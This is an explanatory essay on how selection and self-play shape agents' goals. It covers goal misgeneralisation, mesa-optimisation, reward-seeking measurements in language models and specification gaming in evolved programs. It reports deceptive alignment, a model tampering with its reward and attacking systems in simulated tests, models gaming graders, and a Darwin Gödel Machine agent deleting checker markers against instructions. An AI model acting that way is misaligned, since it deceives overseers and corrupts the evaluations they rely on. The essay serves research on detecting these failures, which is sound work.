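Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, ran R-Zero for five rounds on a model with 4 billion parameters. Its average score on seven maths benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell back to 42.9 by the fifth. A model twice the size fell only from 54.7 to 53.1, still above its starting score of 49.2.

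They blame repetition that the penalty failed to catch. The penalty covered only the current batch, so the challenger could reuse questions from earlier rounds. It could also repeat a question in different words, since a puzzle about chickens and rabbits may need the same calculation as one about cars and wheels. The challenger's questions were of the right difficulty, but when another language model compared them with the most similar old ones, it judged 71% to be repeats at first and 84% by the end.

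R-Diverse adds a memory of all past questions and penalises new ones that resemble them. To detect similar questions that are worded differently, it turns each question into a short program that would solve it and compares the programs. It also mixes old questions into the solver's training so that the solver can still answer them. With these changes, the smaller model improved in every round and reached 52.6, compared with 49.6 without the memory penalty and the old questions.

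R-Diverse's questions also became harder. The first-round solver correctly answered 55% of the first round's questions but only 41% of the fifth round's. The fifth-round solver answered 60.5% of the first set and 50.5% of the second. The memory serves much the same purpose as the stored opponents in AlphaStar's league, which stopped agents from cycling through the same strategies. But it only slowed the repetition, and 53% of the questions in the last round were still repeats. Five rounds are too few to establish that the improvement would continue.

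### Widening the supply of games

Two other 2026 projects tried to prevent plateaus by varying the tasks more. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) started with tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. Language models invented 26 more two-player games, and the system expanded all 29 into 336 variants with different rules, sizes or notation. Fixed code calculated the rewards, so a faulty game could not award points arbitrarily. A second language model also wrote its own version of each game from the rules, and the system rejected the game if the two versions produced different results.

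A 4-billion-parameter model first learned to imitate a larger model's play in these games, which raised its average on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5. It then trained by playing against itself, which raised the average to 64.9. Imitation therefore accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the improvement. Across four models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points.

Increasing the variety of games from four families to 23 raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5 when the amount of imitation data stayed the same. This is evidence that varied games make good teaching material, but it is weak evidence about whether competition in them can continue indefinitely.

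Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, let a single model write whole environments as programs, including the rules, the rewards and the checks, and then learn to act in them. To find environments that are hard but possible, the model also writes a hint for each one. The designer role earns a reward based on the gap between the average result with the hint and without it:

r = (average return with hint) − (average return without hint)

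In one environment, the hint raised the average from 0.30 to 0.65, a gap of 0.35. The gap is near zero both for tasks the model has mastered and for tasks it cannot do even with help. This gap makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on how close the solver's success rate is to a target range of 40% to 60%.

SPADE uses a single model in both roles, like the method that collapsed to multiplying by three, but its designer reads fresh extracts each round from a collection of 15,000 maths and science documents. The designer also has a memory of earlier environments in which the hint made a large difference. SPADE raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks from 50.2 to 58.3, while training on a fixed set of environments reached 53.0 at best. Most of the gain was on reasoning puzzles, and competition maths improved by only about a point.

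Lasting progress therefore does not strictly require separate roles, and R-Zero shows that separate roles are not enough to produce it. A source of new material that does not depend on the solver's current habits seems to matter at least as much. Even so, late in SPADE's training, the solver won between 20% and 80% of the time in only about a third of new environments.

### New means to a fixed end

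Competition rewarded hiders for building shelters only because shelters kept them out of sight. Baker and colleagues tested whether the agents could use such skills elsewhere by retraining them on five new tasks with new rewards. On three of the tasks, which involved memory, navigation and placing boxes, the agents did slightly better than both curiosity-trained agents and networks trained from scratch. But they learned to build a shelter around an object slightly more slowly than networks trained from scratch, so the shelter-building skill they had learned over hundreds of millions of games did not transfer easily to a different purpose.

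Baker and colleagues found that changing the reward changed the behaviour. In one variant, hiders had to stop seekers from collecting food. They used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in, although the designers had expected them to build a large fort around the food. In another variant, hiders could earn extra points by eating food while out of sight. They learned to build a fort around the whole area where food could appear if it was small and central, but if it was larger, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

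Competition can add a long series of intermediate aims to a fixed goal, including many that the designers did not foresee, but in these experiments it did not change the goal itself. Designers wrote both the rule that rewarded hiders for staying hidden and the rule that rewarded PopuLoRA's teachers for difficult problems.

SPADE comes closest to producing new goals, because its designer role writes a new reward function for each environment, so the solver learns to pursue many objectives that no person specified. The standard for a worthwhile environment is still fixed, however. The benchmarks measure only how well the trained model reasons, writes code and uses tools, so a model could improve on all of them without keeping any of the goals it practised.

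## Whether the selected agent pursues the goal it was selected for

An agent's aims affect its fitness only through its actions, which is why selection could not separate the corridor program that sensed the cheese from the one that always turned right. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, express this in two lines:

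θ* = argmax E[O_base(π_θ)], over all networks θ

π_θ = argmax E[O_mesa(π | θ)], over all behaviours π

In the first line, the training process selects the network θ whose behaviour, π_θ, scores best on the base objective, O_base, which is the outer objective, such as winning the match. In the second line, the network selects the behaviour that scores best on its internal aim, O_mesa. O_mesa does not appear in the first line, so the training process cannot directly select for one aim over another.

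In one of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends only on the lamp. An agent that aims at light and an agent that aims at button presses will both press the button as often as they can. The delay before each reward is a clue that the reward comes from the lamp, but selection still can't separate the two agents, because both collect the same rewards at the same times.

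### A coin that moves

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the problem in trained networks. They used CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The game generates new levels automatically, so memorising a route doesn't help. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

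The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, which Langosco and colleagues distinguish from a failure of capability, where the agent dies or gets stuck. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous because an agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach bad outcomes.

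The CoinRun agent is goal-directed in the behavioural sense, since it changes its actions from level to level and still reaches the end. But this behaviour would also fit a goal of reaching the wall at the end of the level. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

The network also has a part called the critic, which predicts future reward and helps train the part that acts. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

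Three other games gave similar results:

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually chose the gem (89% of 102 trials) |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

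The agent that chose the gem did not clearly make a mistake, because nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. The keys are a better example of an agent treating a means as an end. The agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key, but it collected keys it could never use. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

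Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes for the intended goal when these occur alongside the reward in training and are easier to learn, either because they are simpler to recognise or because they come up more often. For a similar reason, Singh and colleagues' best reward function penalised thirst, although only hunger affected fitness.

### How much variety prevents it

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. In the maze, the agent needed more variation. It kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear within quite a large region near the corner.

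Another remedy works after training. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes an agent that trained on the usual levels and then kept learning on levels where the coin had been moved. It learned to pursue the coin there without any further information about rewards.

All these agents learned by gradient training, without a population. Selection among whole agents would probably need moved coins in more than 2% of levels. Suppose 2% of levels have moved coins, and an agent that always runs to the end touches half of those coins on its way and never fails otherwise. It then misses 1% of all coins. Jaderberg and colleagues' first experiments with population-based training scored each reinforcement-learning agent on its last ten episodes. Over ten levels, the agent that runs to the end has a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of missing nothing and tying with a perfect coin-seeker. Over 100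 levels, the chance is still 37%. Each agent could learn from its rare failures through gradient training, but those failures usually wouldn't affect which agents are replaced.

Designers can fix this by selecting on levels in which the coin has moved, but they have to know to vary its position. This is obvious in a game as simple as CoinRun, but less obvious in StarCraft or a large programming project, where there may be thousands of features that usually accompany success.

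### When an agent searches for ways to reach an aim

An agent may need only good reflexes to run right and dodge obstacles. Hubinger and colleagues ask when training would produce a mesa-optimiser, which is a network that itself searches through possible actions or plans and picks those that do best by some standard represented inside it. Whether a network fits this definition depends on how it works internally, whatever its behaviour looks like. A bottle cap, for example, is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because its designer did all the searching.

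Their main argument is that varied tasks favour search. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the number of policies still under consideration. It can spend these bits on tuning habits, but it has to divide them among N situations that each need a different policy. Alternatively, it can spend f(x) of them on building an ability to search, which then supplies x bits in every situation the agent meets. The total for each situation is

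(P − f(x)) / N + x

and Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the x that makes this largest. The table shows the result for P = 100 and a made-up cost of f(x) = x².

| Number of situations (N) | Bits from tuned habits | Bits from search (x) | Share from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.5 | 1 | 2% |
| 4 | 24 | 2 | 8% |
| 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 40% |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

This fits some cases. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, while the best chess and Go programs in 2019 relied on search that their designers had built in. But Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model rests on many questionable assumptions. The most doubtful is probably that every situation needs a completely different policy. The Capture the Flag agents could use the same skills on maps they had never seen, so training did not have to tune those skills again for each map.

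Training tends to favour policies with short descriptions, and a general search procedure for solving mazes can be much shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Training could therefore produce search even if it used only that maze. Memory also makes search easier, because it lets a network store intermediate results. An agent that has to predict people may need some representation of planning, which it could then use to make its own plans.

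Tight limits on computation favour ready-made habits over learned search. So does building search into the system, since the network then has less need to learn its own. Training must also be able to reach search through small improvements, which is a problem for both gradient training and genetic algorithms because a partly formed planning algorithm may be useless.

Training against a population meets several of the favourable conditions. New opponents add new situations, and an agent that can predict its opponent's plans has an advantage. But this training usually lacks the compression bottleneck found in biology. DNA has to specify a brain in a very compressed form, which favours general procedures. Population-based training copies a network's weights directly, so it has no such bottleneck. A system that evolved compact instructions for building networks might have one.

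An agent that searches may still search for the wrong thing. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that aims to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. It cleans well until it finds a way to scatter the dust again. A second robot aims to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner and eventually vacuums up the soil in a potted plant. Either robot would score well in training if the only dust was on the floor.

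Such aims can even have an advantage over the intended one, because the agent doesn't have to work out what leads to a high score. Hubinger and colleagues also describe deceptive alignment, in which a sufficiently capable agent with a different aim understands how the designers will judge it during training. The agent would do what they wanted for as long as it expected them to be judging it, and selection would favour it for doing so.

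Their case is theoretical. They thought that learned search would appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and they pointed out that there was no general, precise definition of an optimiser to test for. The CoinRun results don't establish whether learned search occurs either, since Langosco and colleagues say that an agent can have the wrong goal without doing any internal search.

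### What human goals show

People are the usual example of agents that don't pursue what they were selected for. Roughly speaking, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. Yet people mostly care about food, love, comfort and status, and many use contraception or decide not to have children.

Hubinger and colleagues explain this the same way they explain the cleaning robots. Early humans knew nothing about DNA, and food and company were much easier to pursue directly. A child who cared only about descendants would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces the chance of having children twenty years later. They present the human case as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but do not expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny.

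Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the analogy that treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. The "sharp left turn" is a feared sudden jump in AI capabilities, but the essay also covers goals. Pope argues that modern people learn throughout their lives from modern experiences, so they are a new training run in a new environment, not ancestral people moved into the modern world. It is unsurprising that two training runs with different data produce different behaviour, and this is little evidence of what one trained network will do when its surroundings change.

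Pope also thinks that no sensible developer would copy the split between evolution and learning within a lifetime. A brain that makes two updates per second makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while evolution makes one update per generation. Everything the brain learned is then lost unless culture passes it on. AI developers put most of their computation into one learning process and keep the results, and they can directly reward the behaviour they want.

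How well this reply works for evolutionary training depends on what the copies inherit. In population-based training they inherit learned weights, so the process is even less like human evolution than Pope's argument requires. Habitats is closer to human evolution, because selection acts on reward programs and each new policy learns from scratch. Its policies learn from rewards that survived selection, so the selection rule shapes them less directly. The disparity between learning and selection in Habitats is nowhere near a billion to one, but Pope's claim that developers don't train AI this way is less true of Habitats than of most systems.

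*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes that human goals are a failure, arguing that human intelligence enormously increased the number of copies of human genes, which is success by evolution's measure. That is true so far, but it doesn't establish that people aim to spread their genes, just as the CoinRun agent could collect nearly every coin without aiming for coins while they stayed at the end of the level.

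*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that evolution selected particular traits, which people still have, and that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours them. It concludes that, as far as the analogy with evolution holds, AI systems should be much more likely to do what selection favoured. This is reassuring only if designers would be content with the favoured traits in new conditions, and in CoinRun one of those traits was running right.

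A further objection is that evolution has no goals for people to depart from. A reply to *The evolution argument sucks* argues that gradient descent has no goals either and only carries out the optimisation. This seems right, because the comparison requires only a quantity that determines what survives training and an agent that may or may not pursue it.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, uses evolution more narrowly, to rebut the argument that training will produce agents that aim at reward because it selects agents for high reward. Turner argues that this inference is invalid in general, because evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce creatures that aim to maximise it. One counterexample is enough to show this, however different evolution and gradient training may be. Pope's position is compatible with Turner's, because Pope objects to a stronger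 claim, that human history makes such a mismatch likely in AI.

In Turner's own account, reward strengthens whatever produced it. If a person rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up, even if the robot never thinks about reward. If the bin is also the only red object in training, selecting for reward selects equally for reaching red objects, so reward-seekers have no advantage over agents that pursue the bin.

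That argument is strongest when the grader rewards good work and nothing else. If the grader sometimes rewards bad work, training will favour an agent that aims at reward, because it will outscore one that aims at the task. An agent can aim at reward only if it has some idea of what the grader rewards. A robot that starts with a blank network has no such idea, but a language model has read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner's essay explicitly leaves this case out of its analysis.

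The human example therefore shows that selection can produce agents with other aims, but it is a poor guide to how often AI training will do so. *Two notions of a goal* describes a similar limit: with few exceptions, such as suckling, people learn particular targets from feedback rather than being born with them. CoinRun is better evidence about networks because the same trained agent played both the old levels and the new ones, so Pope's objection about separate training runs does not apply.

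### Measuring which goal explains behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues scored the mouse and its cheese using a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For each of an agent's decisions, MEG takes the average log-probability that the best goal-based model gives to the agent's choice and subtracts the average that random guessing gives. It then adds up these differences. The goal-based models choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected payoff). If β is 0, the model acts at random, and if β is very large, it nearly always takes the best action. MEG uses the β that predicts the agent best. For a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time, with a payoff of 1 for getting it and −1 for missing it, the best β is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the payoffs doubled, the best β would halve, so the score doesn't depend on the payoff's units.

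A simplified CoinRun shows what the measure can detect. Suppose the agent makes one choice, left or right, and always goes right.

| Where the coin is | MEG towards the coin | MEG towards the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Left or right equally often | 0 | 0.69 |

Neither selection nor the measure can distinguish the two goals using the training levels alone, but the measure can once the coin is somewhere else. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a goal may predict behaviour well in one set of conditions only because it correlates with the true goal there.

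"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how well a goal predicts an agent's behaviour, on a 4×10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal square while wind blows it towards a cliff. As the agent's actions were made more random, its score fell towards zero. The score for the stated goal also fell when the goal region was enlarged, although the agent was still acting optimally. Many policies reach a large region, so reaching it is weak evidence that the agent is pursuing it. The score stayed higher when MEG was calculated over many possible goals, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a goal consisting of just those squares predicted its behaviour well.

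The choice of which outcomes to examine can completely change the answer. Any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly those actions. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would therefore not be very informative. If investigators leave out the outcome the agent pursues, the agent's score may be misleadingly low. The calculation also requires running different policies in the environment and may be intractable for large systems.

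Langosco and colleagues used a related test in a small grid world. It compares how well an agent's path fits the pursuit of some goal with how well it fits a device following a fixed policy. The test assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to an agent that went to where the goal used to be, the same as to one that found the goal wherever it was. It assigned 0.07 to a policy that had memorised its route and then got lost. The test can therefore distinguish an incompetent agent from one that competently pursues the wrong goal, but it requires a list of possible goals, which is hard to write for much larger environments.

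### Language models that aim at the grade

Language models add a further difficulty because they may recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) illustrates this with King Lear, who divides his kingdom according to how much his daughters say they love him. The daughters know what he is judging, so their answers are poor evidence of their feelings.

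The 2025 test that compared models' performance with their abilities has the same weakness. It can show that a model isn't trying hard at the goal it was given, but a model that tries hard may be doing so for some other reason.

Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model to have a hidden objective so that they could practise finding one. They taught it about errors in the reward models used to train chatbots, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* reports that they confirmed the result with tests outside the training conditions. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a similar model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others could test their methods on it. Investigators can check their answers on such models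 because the objective is known, but a method that finds a deliberately trained objective may still miss one that arose by accident.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research looked for an aim that nobody had given the models. That aim was reward-seeking, which they define as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one of their examples, a user asks a model for a random odd number, while stray text mentions a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

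Models may distrust claims that appear in a prompt, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs by further training. They wrote fictional articles and textbooks about, for example, a grader that rewards a compact Python construction called a list comprehension, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is:

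grader gap = (how often the first copy uses comprehensions) − (how often the second copy does)

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model that ignores both preferences scores 0, and one that always follows the leadership scores −100. The contrast matters because a model tested with only one belief might use comprehensions just because it infers that the user wants them too.

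Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the leadership, the gap stayed near zero. Reinforcement learning apparently made the model more sensitive to the grader specifically, not to authority in general.

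The pattern also appeared in tests of honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. The late version's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept this promise much more than the early version's did. The late version might therefore not stay honest if it thought nobody was grading it.

The researchers tested the measure on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat at tasks. The cheating model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. They also trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly showed whom each model had been trained to please.

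This is good evidence that beliefs about the grader can change what a model does, and it does not rely on the model's explanation of its own behaviour. But it does not establish that the model values reward for its own sake, because the definition deliberately includes a model that pleases the grader to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. A reader commenting on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* adds that it is odd for OpenAI's leadership to have a strong policy about loops, which might make the policy easier to disregard. The same reader notes that the o3 run lacked safety training, although gpt-oss-120b had received some and still leaned towards the grader.

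Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* that Anthropic has since trained a large model on many tasks it could cheat at. The model later attacked outside systems in simulated tests and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. Tampering is stronger evidence than ordinary cheating that a model aims for reward, because it raises the score without even appearing to do the task.

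## Strict rules, a clear goal and a supervising system

An agent can tamper with its reward function only if it can reach the machinery that calculates the reward. The players in Capture the Flag, StarCraft II and Core War could not reach it. They had rules they could not change, a clear goal that a program could score, and a supervising system that arranged matches and decided which agents to keep. Only some parts of these features are necessary for evolving capable agents.

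### Rules the players cannot change

Selection favours anything that raises the score. If a flaw lets an agent raise its score by changing the game or the scoreboard, its copies will spread just as they would if it had played well. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprises in evolving programs, and in many of them the programs exploited a flaw of this kind.

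GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving its code. Versions of a program that pass more tests are likely to have more offspring. In one reported experiment, the tests compared each version's output with the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many versions suddenly got perfect scores, although they were still broken. One of them had deleted the files, and the scoring code gave full marks when there was nothing to compare. The other versions then got full marks too, so the score could no longer separate working programs from broken ones.

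Another account comes from a 1997 class tournament at the University of Texas at Austin, in which programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could choose squares extremely far away. When it did, its opponents tried to expand their stored boards to include the square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The network won many games this way without playing well.

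Neither exploit required any idea of cheating. A change only had to make the code delete a file or name a distant square, and selection kept it because it scored well. A gamed score is therefore not enough to show that an agent aims at the score.

The game itself can be quite permissive. Warriors in Core War may overwrite each other's code, and the seekers in hide-and-seek rode on boxes because of a flaw in the simulated physics. Both still improved at what the designers scored, because they could not alter the scoring. A flawed game may produce skills that are useless elsewhere, but a score that players can edit is worse, because it no longer measures skill. The scoring therefore has to be protected. A flawless game is helpful but not necessary, and it may be unattainable. An evolved player of the Atari game *Q\*bert* raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million through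 a bug that the game's original developers had not known about.

Engineers who evolve programs with language models now protect the scoring in several ways. In *Progress over Points* (2025), the model may change any part of a training program, but the test environment replaces the program's data and its formula for measuring error with its own. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) recommends accepting only small edits, because models that could rewrite whole files gamed the score more often and more subtly.

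A single missing check can spoil a run. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes evolved programs that were supposed to choose which parts of a language model's working memory to discard. Two of the first four runs scored 95.6, the same as a model that discarded nothing, because their programs discarded nothing either. The scoring code did not check that the output fit the size limit. The researchers added that check and corrected the programs, but had to throw out a later result for the same kind of exploit.

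### The Darwin Gödel Machine

It is harder to keep agents away from the scoreboard when they are supposed to rewrite themselves. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system of this kind. It takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change instead:

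1. A supervising program picks a parent from an archive, which at first contains a single coding agent.
2. A language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. It joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

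Each agent is a program built around a language model whose weights stay fixed. Only the tools, instructions and working methods evolve, so the experiment provides little evidence about how selection might shape goals inside a network.

The chance that an agent becomes a parent is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so it is nearly three times as likely to be chosen.

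Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, and on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. They also tested versions with one part removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
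| The starting agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The evolved agents had better editing tools, and they made several attempts at a task before choosing the best one. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

The language model that proposed improvements had access to the benchmark's private tests, so it might have built the answers into the agent. Results on other tasks suggest that it mostly did not. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks and the starting agent solved 19.0%.

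In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues evolved agents to stop the language model from falsely writing that it had run a test and that the test had passed. The agents' code recorded each real use of a tool with special markers. A checking program then searched for these markers in the model's own text, where they would appear only if the model was imitating a tool call. After two modifications, one agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 by removing the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the checker found no imitations. Another agent made real progress on the problem and scored 1.67.

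The researchers had hidden the checker's code from the agents, and found that gaming was more common when the code was visible. Hiding it was not enough here because the checker relied on records that the agent's own code produced. Protecting a score therefore requires protecting everything that feeds into it. It is unclear why the language model removed the markers. A comment in the new code describes the change as a move to a structured format, so the model may only have been tidying the log.

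### Wins that a program can verify

A clear goal lets the supervising system select which agents to copy. The easiest goals to use are those that a program can verify, such as checkmate or fitting 26 circles into a square without overlaps. Deciding whether an essay is insightful or a scientific paper deserves publication requires judgement, and a judge can be inconsistent, biased or open to flattery.

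A verifiable goal can still be the wrong one. When researchers used GenProg to repair a faulty sorting program, they tested whether the output was in order but forgot to test whether it contained the original numbers. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list is never out of order.

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, found that stronger models exploit such gaps more. Their system, Vesper, evolves programs that try to pack 26 circles into a square and maximise the sum of the radii. The best human result is 2.634. When nothing checked the programs for cheating, the stronger of two models, GPT-5.2-Codex, produced some that scored more than ten billion. The researchers then added a second AI agent to read each program and reject any that exploited the scoring.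 It rejected about 8% of the stronger model's programs in one set-up and 17% in another, but none of the weaker model's. The researchers did only two runs per set-up, all on a single problem, but *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) also reports that nearly every leading coding model it tested tried to game its reward, even in an environment hardened against this.

Ishibashi and colleagues warn that a single inflated score could dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless, but this did not happen in their runs. After they discarded the impossible scores, the stronger model's best packing scored 2.636 without a referee. With a referee, its best score was the same in one set-up and slightly lower in the other. The referee made the scores more trustworthy but used part of the budget.

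*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, tried a goal that depends on judgement. Its agents read AI research papers and predicted whether a conference had accepted them. On papers not used during evolution, the best agents had a median score of 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an existing AI reviewer. The starting agent scored zero, but only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Because AI judges tend to overfit, the researchers chose parents by their scores on a separate set of papers.

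A program can verify agreement with past decisions, but that does not verify quality. An agent that learned the reviewers' prejudices might score as well as one that noticed errors in the papers, and Zhang and colleagues say they are not testing whether the agents write good reviews. Their results suggest that selection can improve agents even when the goal is not directly verifiable. The agents then improve at the substitute measure, so it matters how closely that measure matches what people want.

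### More search towards a wrong target

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, study this question with a simple mathematical model. Each member of a lineage chooses action *a* with probability f and action *b* otherwise. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the actions, the same one for everybody. Those who chose it have m offspring each, and the others have none. If *a* is the right choice with probability p, the lineage's expected logarithmic growth per generation is

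I(f) = ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

This is largest when f = p. If *a* is right 90% of the time, the best lineage has 90% of its members choose *a* and 10% choose *b*. A lineage that always chose *a* would die out the first time *b* was right.

The growth that a lineage loses by behaving differently is

R(p, f) = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This quantity is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and those the lineage acts on, which information theorists use to measure the cost of relying on wrong probabilities. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If the true probability is 0.9 and the lineage uses 0.6, the loss is

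0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226 nats

per generation. The typical growth factor is therefore about 20% smaller (e^(−0.226) = 0.80), and after ten generations the lineage is typically about a tenth of the size it could have been.

Lo and Zhao use this loss to compare three kinds of evolution after the environment changes. A few members of the population already have the new best behaviour, and the rest still have the old one. In Darwinian evolution, behaviour never changes within a lineage, so the population adapts only as the well-adapted members multiply. In Lamarckian evolution, the poorly adapted members also learn. They close a fixed fraction λ of the remaining gap to the new best behaviour in each generation, and their offspring inherit the improvement. In agent-directed evolution, the poorly adapted members first create n variants of themselves, each of which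 closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a maximum of ρ. They keep the variant that an evaluator rates best and then learn as in the Lamarckian case.

The table shows Lo and Zhao's simulations of a change in p from 0.4 to 0.6. One member in 10,000 is well adapted at the start, λ is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5.

| Kind of evolution | Generations to remove 90% of the loss | Generations to remove 99% |
|---|---|---|
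| Darwinian | 125 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, 1 variant | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, 10 variants | 2.0 | 3.9 |

In the long run, the loss shrinks exponentially at these rates:

- Darwinian: 2Δ, where Δ is the growth advantage of the new best behaviour over the old one.
- Lamarckian: −2 ln(1 − λ).
- Agent-directed: −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G, where G is the average of −ln(1 − ρU) and U is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1.

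In the simulated example, the rate is 0.16 for Darwinian evolution, 0.21 for Lamarckian evolution and 0.82 with one variant. Lamarckian evolution is faster than Darwinian only if learning is effective enough, which here means λ must exceed 1 − e^(−Δ), or 0.078. With λ at 0.05, the Lamarckian rate would be 0.10. Learning weakens selection by making the two groups more alike, and slow learning does not make up for this.

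All this assumes that the evaluator has the right target. Lo and Zhao also consider the case where the target is wrong. They prove that the agents approach it exactly as quickly as they would have approached the right one, and that they get there sooner with more variants.

Suppose the true probability is 0.9, the evaluator's target is 0.6 and the agents start at 0.8. Learning alone closes 10% of the gap to the target each generation. If a variant can close up to half the gap, learning and the best of eight variants together close half the gap on average. The table treats these averages as exact. The evaluator sees the measured loss, R(0.6, f), while the true loss is R(0.9, f).

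| Generation | Learning alone: behaviour | Measured loss | True loss | With eight variants: behaviour | Measured loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.105 | 0.037 | 0.80 | 0.105 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.082 | 0.050 | 0.70 | 0.023 | 0.116 |
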